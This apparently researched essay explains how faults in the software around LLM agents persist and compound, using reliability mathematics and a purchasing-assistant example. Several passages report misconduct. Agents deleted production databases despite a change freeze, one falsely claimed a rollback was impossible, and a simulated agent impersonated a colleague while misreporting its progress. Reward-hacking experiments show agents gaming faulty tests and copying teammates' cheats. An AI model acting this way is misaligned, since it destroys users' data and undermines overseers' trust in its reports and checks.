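# Why errors in the infrastructure around an AI model compound differently from errors in its outputs

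## What is the difference between a wrong output and a faulty component?

A large language model, the kind of AI that answers questions and writes text, usually runs inside ordinary software that supplies its instructions, looks up documents, stores notes from earlier conversations and passes on its answers. If the model gives a wrong answer on one occasion, that is an output error. A fault in the surrounding software, or infrastructure, can spoil one answer after another. The two can look the same to a user, but only the infrastructure fault is still there at the next request.

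Suppose a company's buyers use an AI purchasing assistant. One supplier's contract requires the company to pay invoices within 30 days, but when a buyer asks about the payment deadline, the assistant answers 60 days. The error could have several different causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens between the question and the answer.

### The path of one request

The buyer's question is first about the harness, the software that builds the model's input, calls tools, keeps track of state and decides when to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, as a model plus a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that a test of an agent tests both together. A bad score alone therefore does not show which of the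 two went wrong.

The harness builds the context, which is the text the model can see when it produces an output. For the buyer's question, the context might include standing instructions from the company, the conversation so far, a few memory entries (notes saved in earlier tasks) and passages from the retrieval index, a searchable store that here contains the supplier contracts. Cloudflare, which offers a platform for running agents, says a harness usually assembles system prompts, memory, retrieved context and per-turn instructions, and also calls the model and runs tools. A router may then choose which model handles the request, often a cheap one for easy questions and a stronger one for hard ones. If the model's answer calls for a tool, say to look up an invoice or schedule a payment, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Finally, the harness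 shows the buyer the reply, and it may save something.

The model itself does not store the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its models as stateless, so developers send the full conversation with every request. (A feature in beta lets the interface hold a conversation, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request.) When a chatbot refers to something a user typed ten minutes ago, the harness has usually stored that text and sent it back to the model. Developers can also write the assistant's earlier turns themselves, and the model receives these invented turns as part of the history.

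The state that lasts is spread across the other parts. A part that keeps state from one request to the next is a persistent component, and a fault in it generally stays until someone removes it.

| Part | What it does for one request | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Holds everything the model can see | Nothing, unless the harness saves it |
| Model | Produces the answer | Its weights, unchanged by the request |
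| Memory | Supplies notes from earlier tasks | The old notes and any new ones |
| Retrieval index | Supplies passages from documents | The documents, current or not |
| Router | Picks the model or server | Its rules |
| Cache | Supplies results computed earlier | Those results, until they expire |
| Prompts and settings | Fix instructions, limits and tools | All of them, until someone edits them |

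*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, extends the list to task ledgers, permissions, credentials and the triggers that start an agent without a user's prompt. It contrasts agents that reset after each task with "always-on" agents, whose behaviour depends on state from earlier tasks. To show that an agent that resets is behaving well, it can be enough to show that its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. This is not enough for an agent with stored state because, for instance, a saved credential can still grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

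Researchers have catalogued hundreds of faults in these parts. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) groups the root causes of 409 bugs in the toolkits that developers use to build agents. The causes specific to agents include mismatches with the model service, mishandled context and poorly coordinated workflows, including routing problems. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists complex state management and drifting software dependencies among the root causes, and finds recurring links between faults in one component and symptoms in another. These links are based on which labels occur together, so they do not establish how a fault leads to a symptom. A collection of bugs also cannot show how often such faults occur compared with ordinary wrong answers.

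### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computers had terms for this distinction long before language models existed. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

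In the purchasing assistant, the fault might be a contract that someone uploaded years ago and never replaced when the terms changed. The error is the wrong number that enters the context when the harness copies the contract's payment clause. The failure occurs when the buyer receives the answer "60 days".

None of these steps has to follow from the one before. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until something activates it, in this case a question about that supplier. An error can also disappear harmlessly if the system never needs the part of the state that contains it, or if something overwrites it in time. For example, the harness might fetch the current contract alongside the old one, and the model might use the right clause.

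The phrase "output error" fits this scheme awkwardly, because the engineers would call a wrong answer from the model a failure of the model, which is one component among several. But the definitions are recursive, so when one component fails, its failure is a fault in whatever relies on it, and the chain starts again there.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, *chain of threats*, separates permanent faults from transient ones and includes the case of a chip that malfunctions in the heat and works again once it has cooled. The chip's fault is transient, but the slides also mention an undersized fan that allows the overheating, and that fault remains after the chip cools. For the parts around an AI model, "persistent" is a better word than "permanent", since somebody can usually correct a document or a setting, but the fault remains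 until they do.

Retrying a task is a noisy way to tell a transient fault from a persistent one when a language model is involved, because the model's outputs vary between runs. Avižienis and colleagues treat recurrence as a sign that a fault is not intermittent, but Anthropic notes that an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. A right answer on the second attempt therefore doesn't prove that the infrastructure is sound, nor does a repeated wrong answer prove that it is faulty, since the model's weights persist too. A model that misreads a certain kind of clause every time has a lasting fault, even if the system saves nothing between runs.

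### Four causes of the same wrong answer

The buyer's "60 days" could have any of these histories:

- Chat version: the correct contract is in the context, and the model misreads it once, in a chat that nobody saves.
- Memory version: the model makes the same misreading, and the harness saves "payment due in 60 days" to a memory that all the company's assistants share.
- Index version: the model reads its material correctly, but the retrieval index still holds an outdated contract with a 60-day term.
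- Router version: a setting sends all contract questions to a weaker model, which often confuses the payment term with other periods in the same document, such as a 60-day notice period.

In the chat version, the harm probably stops with one buyer. If that buyer asks a colleague to check, the colleague's assistant will most likely answer 30, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. In the memory and index versions, buyer after buyer gets 60, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Avižienis and colleagues call the extreme case, in which every user perceives the same incorrect service, a consistent failure. Routine checks on the storage would not help, since they confirm only that nobody has altered or damaged an item, and an intact item can still be wrong, as Wang and colleagues note.

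The router version is harder to see. It is a configuration fault, meaning a wrong setting of parameters, and it need not repeat any particular mistake. The weaker model may get this supplier right and then give the wrong termination date for another. Under the 2004 taxonomy, faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors but can produce distinct ones. The company sees more mistakes on contract questions in general, but there is no wrong sentence in storage to find and correct.

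People can easily blame a model for what the infrastructure did. Wang and colleagues scanned 184 failed runs in a public collection called Who&When. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a call from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and ended its work. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers attributed the failure to the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 runs and to another agent, usually the one that browses the web, in the other 21. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but the answer that counted as wrong came from the harness. All 26 crashes occurred among 58 runs of a single system, so the share is weak evidence about agents in general, but the case shows how a log full of agents' messages can draw attention away from the software underneath.

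### Three kinds of compounding

When people say that mistakes in AI systems "compound", they may mean any of three processes.

Chaining happens within one run, when a wrong step causes errors in the steps that follow. The assistant takes 60 days as given, works out a due date from it, moves the payment into a later month's cash plan and drafts an email telling the supplier when to expect the money. Each step is sensible given the one before. Anthropic is referring to this when it warns that mistakes can propagate and compound as agents work over many turns. Chaining doesn't require saved memory and stops when the run ends, though that doesn't undo any email already sent.

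A faulty component affects every use of it until someone removes it. With the outdated contract, Monday's wrong answer does not cause Tuesday's, since both come from the same document. The harm from this single fault accumulates with each question people ask before someone replaces the file.

Self-reproduction occurs when a fault's effects create new copies of it. For example, an assistant preparing an overview of suppliers might read the 60-day memory entry and repeat the figure in the overview, which the harness then saves. There are now two faulty records, and either can lead to a third. The overview is a descendant record, a stored item produced with the help of a faulty one, and it remains even if the original entry is deleted.

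Chaining depends on the length of the run, accumulation depends on how long the fault stays in use, and self-reproduction depends on how many new faulty records each old one produces. A repair that ends accumulation, for example replacing one document, may not stop self-reproduction if copies of the fault already exist.

Evidence on the first process comes from Wang and colleagues, who examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. In 74 of the runs, the system kept incorrect state and reused it, and in 23 a single error influenced several later events. A language model annotated the runs, and the study reports no check of agreement between human annotators, so the exact counts are uncertain.

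They also describe a run in a simulated software company that contains both a chain of errors and a lasting fault. An agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting stopped when the run ended, but the account kept its new name, and in a real company anyone who later looked up Alex Turner might have found that account.

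### How an output becomes part of the infrastructure

The chat version and the memory version of the payment example begin with the same misreading. They diverge when the harness saves the answer, but the saved answer has no effect until a later request reads it. Ding and colleagues include this condition in their definition of an always-on agent, where state that the system writes but never reads is inert. An output becomes part of the infrastructure once the harness has saved it and read it again, so the model's failure on Monday becomes a fault for the request that reads it on Tuesday.

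In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the process as a causal diagram of questions, answers and memory. An answer can affect the next round in two ways. The system can extract something from the answer and store it in memory, and the stored text then shapes later answers. The answer can also change the user's next question. For example, a buyer who has just read "60 days" may ask whether the invoice can wait until next month, and so put the mistake back into the context themselves.

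An error can travel through the user without any long-term memory, so whether an output was saved doesn't fully separate a wrong output from a faulty component. Even an unsaved chat has a little persistence, because the harness sends the earlier turns back with each new message. But a false premise in a conversation lasts as long as the conversation and affects the people in it, while an entry in shared memory can reach anyone in the company who asks about that supplier.

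Saving the sentence can also change how much weight it gets. In the chat, "60 days" appeared in the same context as the contract clause that contradicted it, but the memory entry may later appear without that clause. Ding and colleagues describe how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search favours it, and Wang and colleagues warn of summaries that change "not checked" to "verified".

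Some stored faults don't begin as outputs. The outdated contract was in the index because a person forgot to replace a file, and whoever configured the router set its rule. A better main model would probably prevent the misreading behind the chat and memory versions. It wouldn't fix the index version, because it would report the outdated term just as clearly, or the router version, because the buyer's question would never reach it.

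## How do errors compound when nothing is saved?

In the chat version of the payment error, nothing is saved, but the misreading can still cause errors in later steps before the run ends. The usual way to estimate this risk is to multiply together the probabilities that each step is correct, which gives the probability that the whole run is correct.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a task takes N independent steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^N, which falls to a given level s when N = ln(s)/ln(p). It falls to 50% after about 69 steps if the model is 99% accurate per step, and after about 693 if it is 99.9% accurate.

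| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When per-step accuracy is near 100%, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without a mistake is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long. At 99% accuracy, that is about 69 steps, but only about 10 if the required chance of success is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that gains that look tiny on a single-step test can therefore matter a great deal for long tasks.

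These assumptions don't hold in real runs. Wang and colleagues treat the formula as only a baseline, because an agent may recover from a mistake and because dependence between steps can make the true success rate much higher or lower than p^N. A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce such dependence. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, so the formula gives a 37% success rate over 100 steps. The real rate would be 57%, because all the errors fall in the hard tasks.

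A more general model replaces the fixed error rate with a hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed already. If hₖ is the hazard at step k, the chance of getting through N steps is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N). The simple model, p^N, assumes that the hazard never changes. If an early mistake raises the hazard, errors compound faster than they do in the simple model.

### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

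Logs of real agents suggest that one mistake makes later ones more likely. In one example that Wang and colleagues cite, edits by GPT-4 in SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may not have caused the drop, though, because failed edits are probably more common on hard tasks, where later edits would be more likely to fail anyway. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to deliberately put mistakes into the agent's history.

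Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong.

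All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the simple formula, a model would fail that often only if its accuracy per step were about 95% or lower. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they did only one of these, but they had trouble when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

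Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, which could have been due to the length of the context or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone does some harm, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed near perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

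The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded success at the task, or because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because the checking filled the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

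GPT-5 led with 2,176 additions in a single turn, against 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, but newer models have since replaced both. Thinking models are now common, so self-conditioning in this pure form may be less of a problem than it was. But the running total is an artificial task with one right answer per turn, and agents doing messier work can get stuck in other ways. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, for example an agent that kept rewording the same useless search. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

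### Why recovery matters so much

Under the simple formula, every mistake is fatal. In practice, a task can often still succeed for a while after a mistake enters the context. The assistant may have read "60 days", for instance, but not yet emailed the supplier. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, or otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed.

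A contaminated run that goes on long enough either recovers or fails, and the share that recovers is r/(r + b). With no recovery, every error eventually makes the run fail. If b is 5% and r is 25%, five out of six contaminated spells end in recovery. The table shows the effect on a run of 100 steps, with b at 5% throughout. Wang and colleagues compare no recovery with a recovery rate of 25% in round numbers, and the other cases follow from the same equations.

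| Chance of a new error (q) | Chance of recovery (r) | Spells that end in recovery | Runs not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | none | 11% |
| 1.5% | 0% | none | 31% |
| 3% | 5% | half | 31% |
| 3% | 25% | five in six | 64% |

Recovery matters most because a long run is almost certain to contain an error. At an error rate of 3%, only about 5% of runs get through 100 steps without one, so most of the runs that survive that long must have recovered. Without recovery, the model would have to make errors less than a fifth as often to reach 64%. Recovery matters less on a five-step task, where 86% of runs would contain no error. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured q, r and b in this form for a working agent.

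*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired its own errors on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. A stronger language model, acting as judge, found errors in 84% of runs and 19% of steps. The agent later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in 14% of the runs that contained one. On τ²-Bench, where the agent must follow a company's rules while talking to a simulated customer, it fully repaired only 3% of such runs. The 19% repair rate counts repairs at any later point in the run, so it is closer to r/(r + b), the share of contaminated spells that end in repair, than to r.

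In one of the repairs, a user wanted a budget limit worth 20,000 renminbi. The agent correctly converted the sum to 2,857.14 dollars but then set the limit to 20,000. On its next turn, it noticed the mismatch in its record of the conversation and set the limit again. The agent could recover because the evidence was in its context, it used that evidence, and the tool allowed a second attempt. Agents often don't use such evidence, as Wang and colleagues found in many of the 95 failed runs they examined. Training can help, but Li and Cai's method raised both recovery rates by less than three percentage points over another training method.

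A low recovery rate would also explain a pattern that p^N does not predict. If errors were independent, runs of 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy would mostly contain between 4 and 16 errors each, and few runs would stand out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes a less even pattern in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely escaped. These collapses showed no clear link to the context filling up. The survey concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model" and not a confirmed law. Runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen.

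### What ends the chain

If a run has gone wrong, the simplest remedy is to start another. The same model may misread the contract again, but the new run starts from the clean state.

Sinha and colleagues tested a partial version of this by letting a model see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept going. This worked because each total depends only on the one before it. In most office work, discarding the history would also discard information the agent needs, such as the name of the person who approved a payment. Shortening the history also doesn't correct mistakes in the part that remains.

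Nor does a clean context undo what the run has already done elsewhere.

### Actions that outlast the run

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Closing the session would not have restored the records.

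The agent then made a second error when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. A rollback would have worked, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists the false claim as a cause of delay. So the deletion wasn't strictly irreversible, but the agent's false claim prolonged the damage.

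Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The model chose the command, but the surrounding systems determined how much data the command destroyed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that one request could erase the volume without confirmation. The hosting company, Railway, already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours so that people could cancel them, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway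 eventually recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to software requests.

In the three-state model, a delay of this kind turns what would have been a failed state into a contaminated one, because recovery is now possible. But attempts to recover can also go wrong. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the course platform DataTalks.Club lost its production database when a Claude Code agent tried to delete duplicates it had created by mistake. The hosting provider restored the data within 24 hours. The owner then added backups, restore tests and protection against deletion, and left the agent unchanged.

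These are news stories, so they can't show how often agents do this, and in all three cases somebody got the data back. Other actions can't be undone. Wang and colleagues note that a test database can be reset, but "a sent message stays sent". Starting again can add to the harm, because an agent with a clean context has no record of what the last run did. If the purchasing assistant crashes just after paying an invoice, its replacement may pay it again. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which an agent's action took effect but the confirmation went missing. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A common safeguard is to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. In another benchmark, LIMBO, such keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

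### Errors that other agents copy

A clean context also offers less protection when agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code anyway, for example by returning the wrong value just for that test.

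When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents had a fresh context, in that they had made no errors themselves, but the file exposed them to a teammate's error.

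Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may work as permission, and the code shows a method that passes. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most still copied a cheat that they knew had been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Rejection did not stop the cheating from spreading, because the code remained where others could read it. Vaid did not test whether removing the code would have done so.

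When the file presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, even though their model, gpt-5.6-luna, reasons before it answers. So the immunity that thinking models showed in the running-total task does not extend to every kind of bad example in the context.

Vaid tested how far a single cheat could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12% instead of 30%.

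It is uncertain how much this applies elsewhere. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and most of the agents ran on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is also debatable whether "nothing is saved" describes these teams, because the file of past submissions is a small component that persists from one round to the next, and the errors spread through it.

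The spread mostly stopped where the context really was clean. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

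## What changes when the faulty part is shared and lasts?

Restarting a run clears the errors from its context but doesn't fix an outdated contract, because the harness copies the same clause into the new context. A fault like this can have the same average error rate as a series of one-off mistakes and still cause very different damage.

### The same average, very different days

If a service handles 100,000 requests a day and each request independently has a 1% chance of failing, the number of daily failures has a mean of np = 1,000 and a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)), or about 31. Between 900 and 1,100 requests will fail on nearly every day.

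Suppose instead that all the requests depend on one shared part, which has a 1% chance each day of making them all fail. The mean is still 1,000 failures a day, but the standard deviation is n√(p(1−p)), or about 9,950. No day is close to the average, because nothing fails on 99 days out of 100 and every request fails on the other day.

This makes the shared fault much harder to estimate from experience. If requests fail independently, one day's count is enough to estimate the error rate at close to 1%. When the fault is in the shared part, someone who watches the service for 30 days has a 74% chance of seeing no failures and may conclude that it is perfect.

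If every failure costs a dollar, the two services cost the same in the long run. Clustering matters when the cost depends on how many failures arrive together. Suppose the company's staff can correct 2,000 wrong answers a day. They easily keep up with independent errors, but a single day when the shared part fails leaves them with 50 days of work. However, a day when everything fails is easy to notice.

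In most real cases, failures are related but don't all happen together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for votes, which also works for failures. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. With 100,000 requests, a correlation of only 0.001 multiplies the variance by about 101, which raises the standard deviation from 31 to about 316. A correlation this weak would go unnoticed in a comparison of two answers, but it has a large effect on the total because 100,000 requests contain about five billion pairs.

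### Common-cause failure

The usual protection against random failures is redundancy. If three independent copies of a system each have a probability p = 1% of being wrong, a majority vote fails only when at least two are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1−p) + p³, or about 0.03%. If the errors come from a part that all three copies share, the vote still fails 1% of the time. For example, three purchasing assistants that look up the same outdated contract will all answer 60 days.

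When many failures happen together because they share one faulty part, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Nuclear plants depend heavily on backup equipment, but a backup pump doesn't help if the same cause disables it and the main pump together. When inspectors find a defect in one component, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also adjusts the estimated chance of common-cause failure, because the same defect could have affected every backup of the same kind. It reports that this possibility is often a substantial part of a defect's risk.

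The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put numbers on this. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model assumes that a component fails either on its own or from a common cause that makes the whole group fail at once. If p is a component's total chance of failure and β is the share of that chance due to common causes, then βp is the chance that all the components fail together, and (1−β)p is roughly the chance that a given one fails alone. PTC's version neglects the chance that several independent failures coincide. The table includes that chance and sets p at 1%.

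| Share from common causes (β) | One copy fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Even when only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, a vote of three copies fails about four times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Adding two more copies makes little difference, because no number of copies can bring the failure rate below βp, which here is 0.1%. To do better, the company has to make the shared part more reliable or stop sharing it.

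The model is crude. A shared fault doesn't always affect everything. A faulty router rule, for example, might only make mistakes more likely. β is also hard to estimate, because common-cause failures are rare and software teams often have little failure data.

### How long the fault stays

A common cause that struck for one day and vanished would be bad enough. A fault in a persistent component stays, so the harm also depends on the detection delay, the time between the fault's entry and the moment someone identifies it. If traffic is steady, every wrong answer does equal harm and repair is immediate, then:

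harm = requests per day × share affected × detection delay in days

Suppose an outdated contract spoils 0.1% of 100,000 daily requests, and nobody notices for 20 days. Buyers receive 2,000 wrong answers. Halving either the share of requests affected or the time before someone notices would reduce that to 1,000.

Repair time makes faster detection a little less effective. If detecting the fault takes 20 days and replacing the contract everywhere takes another 10, the fault is active for 30 days, and halving the detection delay removes only a third of the harm.

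How long a fault lasts often depends on the share of requests it affects. A fault that breaks every request might last an hour and cause about 4,200 failures. A fault that spoils 0.5% of requests and goes unnoticed for 60 days causes 30,000 wrong answers, about seven times as many.

If the company relies on complaints to find faults, limiting the share of requests a fault affects may not help at all. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint that somebody investigates. On average, the fault will cause 1,000 wrong answers before that happens, whether it affects 10% of requests or 0.1%, because a smaller share means a proportionally longer wait. The company would do better to check its documents directly or make it easier for buyers to report a doubtful answer.

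Ordinary output errors also add up over time. At an independent error rate of 1%, the service produces 10,000 wrong answers in 10 days without any faulty component. Correcting one of those answers has no effect on the others, but replacing one faulty contract prevents all the later errors it would have caused.

Faults can also overlap. If a new fault enters the infrastructure every 5 days on average and each lasts 20 days, about four are active at any time. This follows from Little's law, a result from the study of queues, in which the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average stay. A team can therefore repair every fault it finds and still have a system that is always partly wrong. The number of active faults falls only if new ones arrive less often or old ones are removed sooner.

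### When faults make copies

So far, one fault has stayed one fault. But the 60-day memory entry can lead to further faulty records, such as the supplier overview. The reproduction factor, g, is the average number of new faulty records that one faulty record causes before it is removed. One original record leads to g records in the next generation, g² in the one after that, and so on. If g is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

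1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

That is 2 records at g = 0.5 and 10 at g = 0.9. The table shows how quickly things change around g = 1.

| g | Average size of the tenth generation | Average total up to then | Eventual average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18.5 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 58 | 171 | no limit |

The average number of new faulty records that each faulty record produces, g, depends on how fast it produces them and how long it lasts. Suppose assistants read a faulty memory record 5 times a day, 2% of those reads lead to a new faulty record, and each record lasts 9 days. Then g is 5 × 0.02 × 9, or 0.9, and one mistake leads to 10 faulty records on average, counting the first. If the company removes records after 4.5 days instead, g falls to 0.45 and the total falls to about 1.8.

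Harm falls even more, because there are fewer faulty records and each one lasts half as long. Assistants would read faulty records about 450 times in the original case and about 41 times after the change. Halving the delay therefore cuts the harm by a factor of 11, compared with a factor of 2 if there were no copying. Halving how many times a day assistants read each record would reduce the harm just as much, since g depends on both.

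These figures assume that each record is copied at the same average rate, regardless of how many others exist, and that people remove records one at a time. Cleanup would work better if people found and deleted a record and all its copies together, and worse if they deleted only the original.

These figures are also averages of widely varying outcomes. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, then at g = 0.9 about 41% of faulty records leave no copies. A few large families bring the average up to 10. Even at g = 1.5, about 42% of faults die out by chance, so a company could watch several wrong entries disappear and still be above the threshold.

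At g of 1 or more, the expected number of wrong entries keeps growing until removal improves or the store saturates. The store can saturate fairly early. Once every note about a supplier gives the wrong deadline, another wrong note hardly changes anything, and the copies may compete for the same few places in the search results. But by then the assistant gives the wrong answer every time. Experiments have measured how long wrong memory entries affect later tasks, but persistence alone doesn't determine g, because an entry can last for months without being copied. A similar threshold applies when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced.

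### Are separate outputs really independent?

The contrast so far assumes that ordinary wrong answers are independent. A sceptic could fairly object that they aren't, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If those weights cause the model to misread a clause for one buyer, it will probably misread the same clause for the next.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses whether Claude should ever take drastic action on its own, such as reporting a fraud it discovers during a task. One reason it gives for caution is that Claude operates at scale, so its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. Elsewhere it suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like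 policies than individual choices".

Measurements support the objection. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions that required estimating hard-to-look-up quantities, and collected about 350 answers per model to each question. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varied between answers. For the median model, the shared part made up 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7%. By the formula for correlated votes, those 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

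The same holds for yes-or-no judgments. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, math solutions and code were correct. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single answer.

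### Whether a different model helps

A company can reduce this problem somewhat by asking different models. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, compared with 0.91 for answers from the same model. Thirty answers from different models would be worth only about 1.7 independent ones. Li and Hai also found correlations of about 0.6 between open models from different families.

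Li and Hai explain the limit with a model in which each judgment combines a factor that all the models share with noise of its own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same structure. It resembles the beta-factor model, except that the shared factor shifts everyone's chance of error up or down instead of making everyone fail at once. Voting averages out the separate noise and leaves the shared factor. If each model is right with probability p, the error of an infinitely large majority vote is

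Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores. At 99% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 0.13%. An unlimited number of these models would do worse than three independent ones, which reach 0.03%. The example combines a measured correlation with an invented accuracy, so it is only a rough guide.

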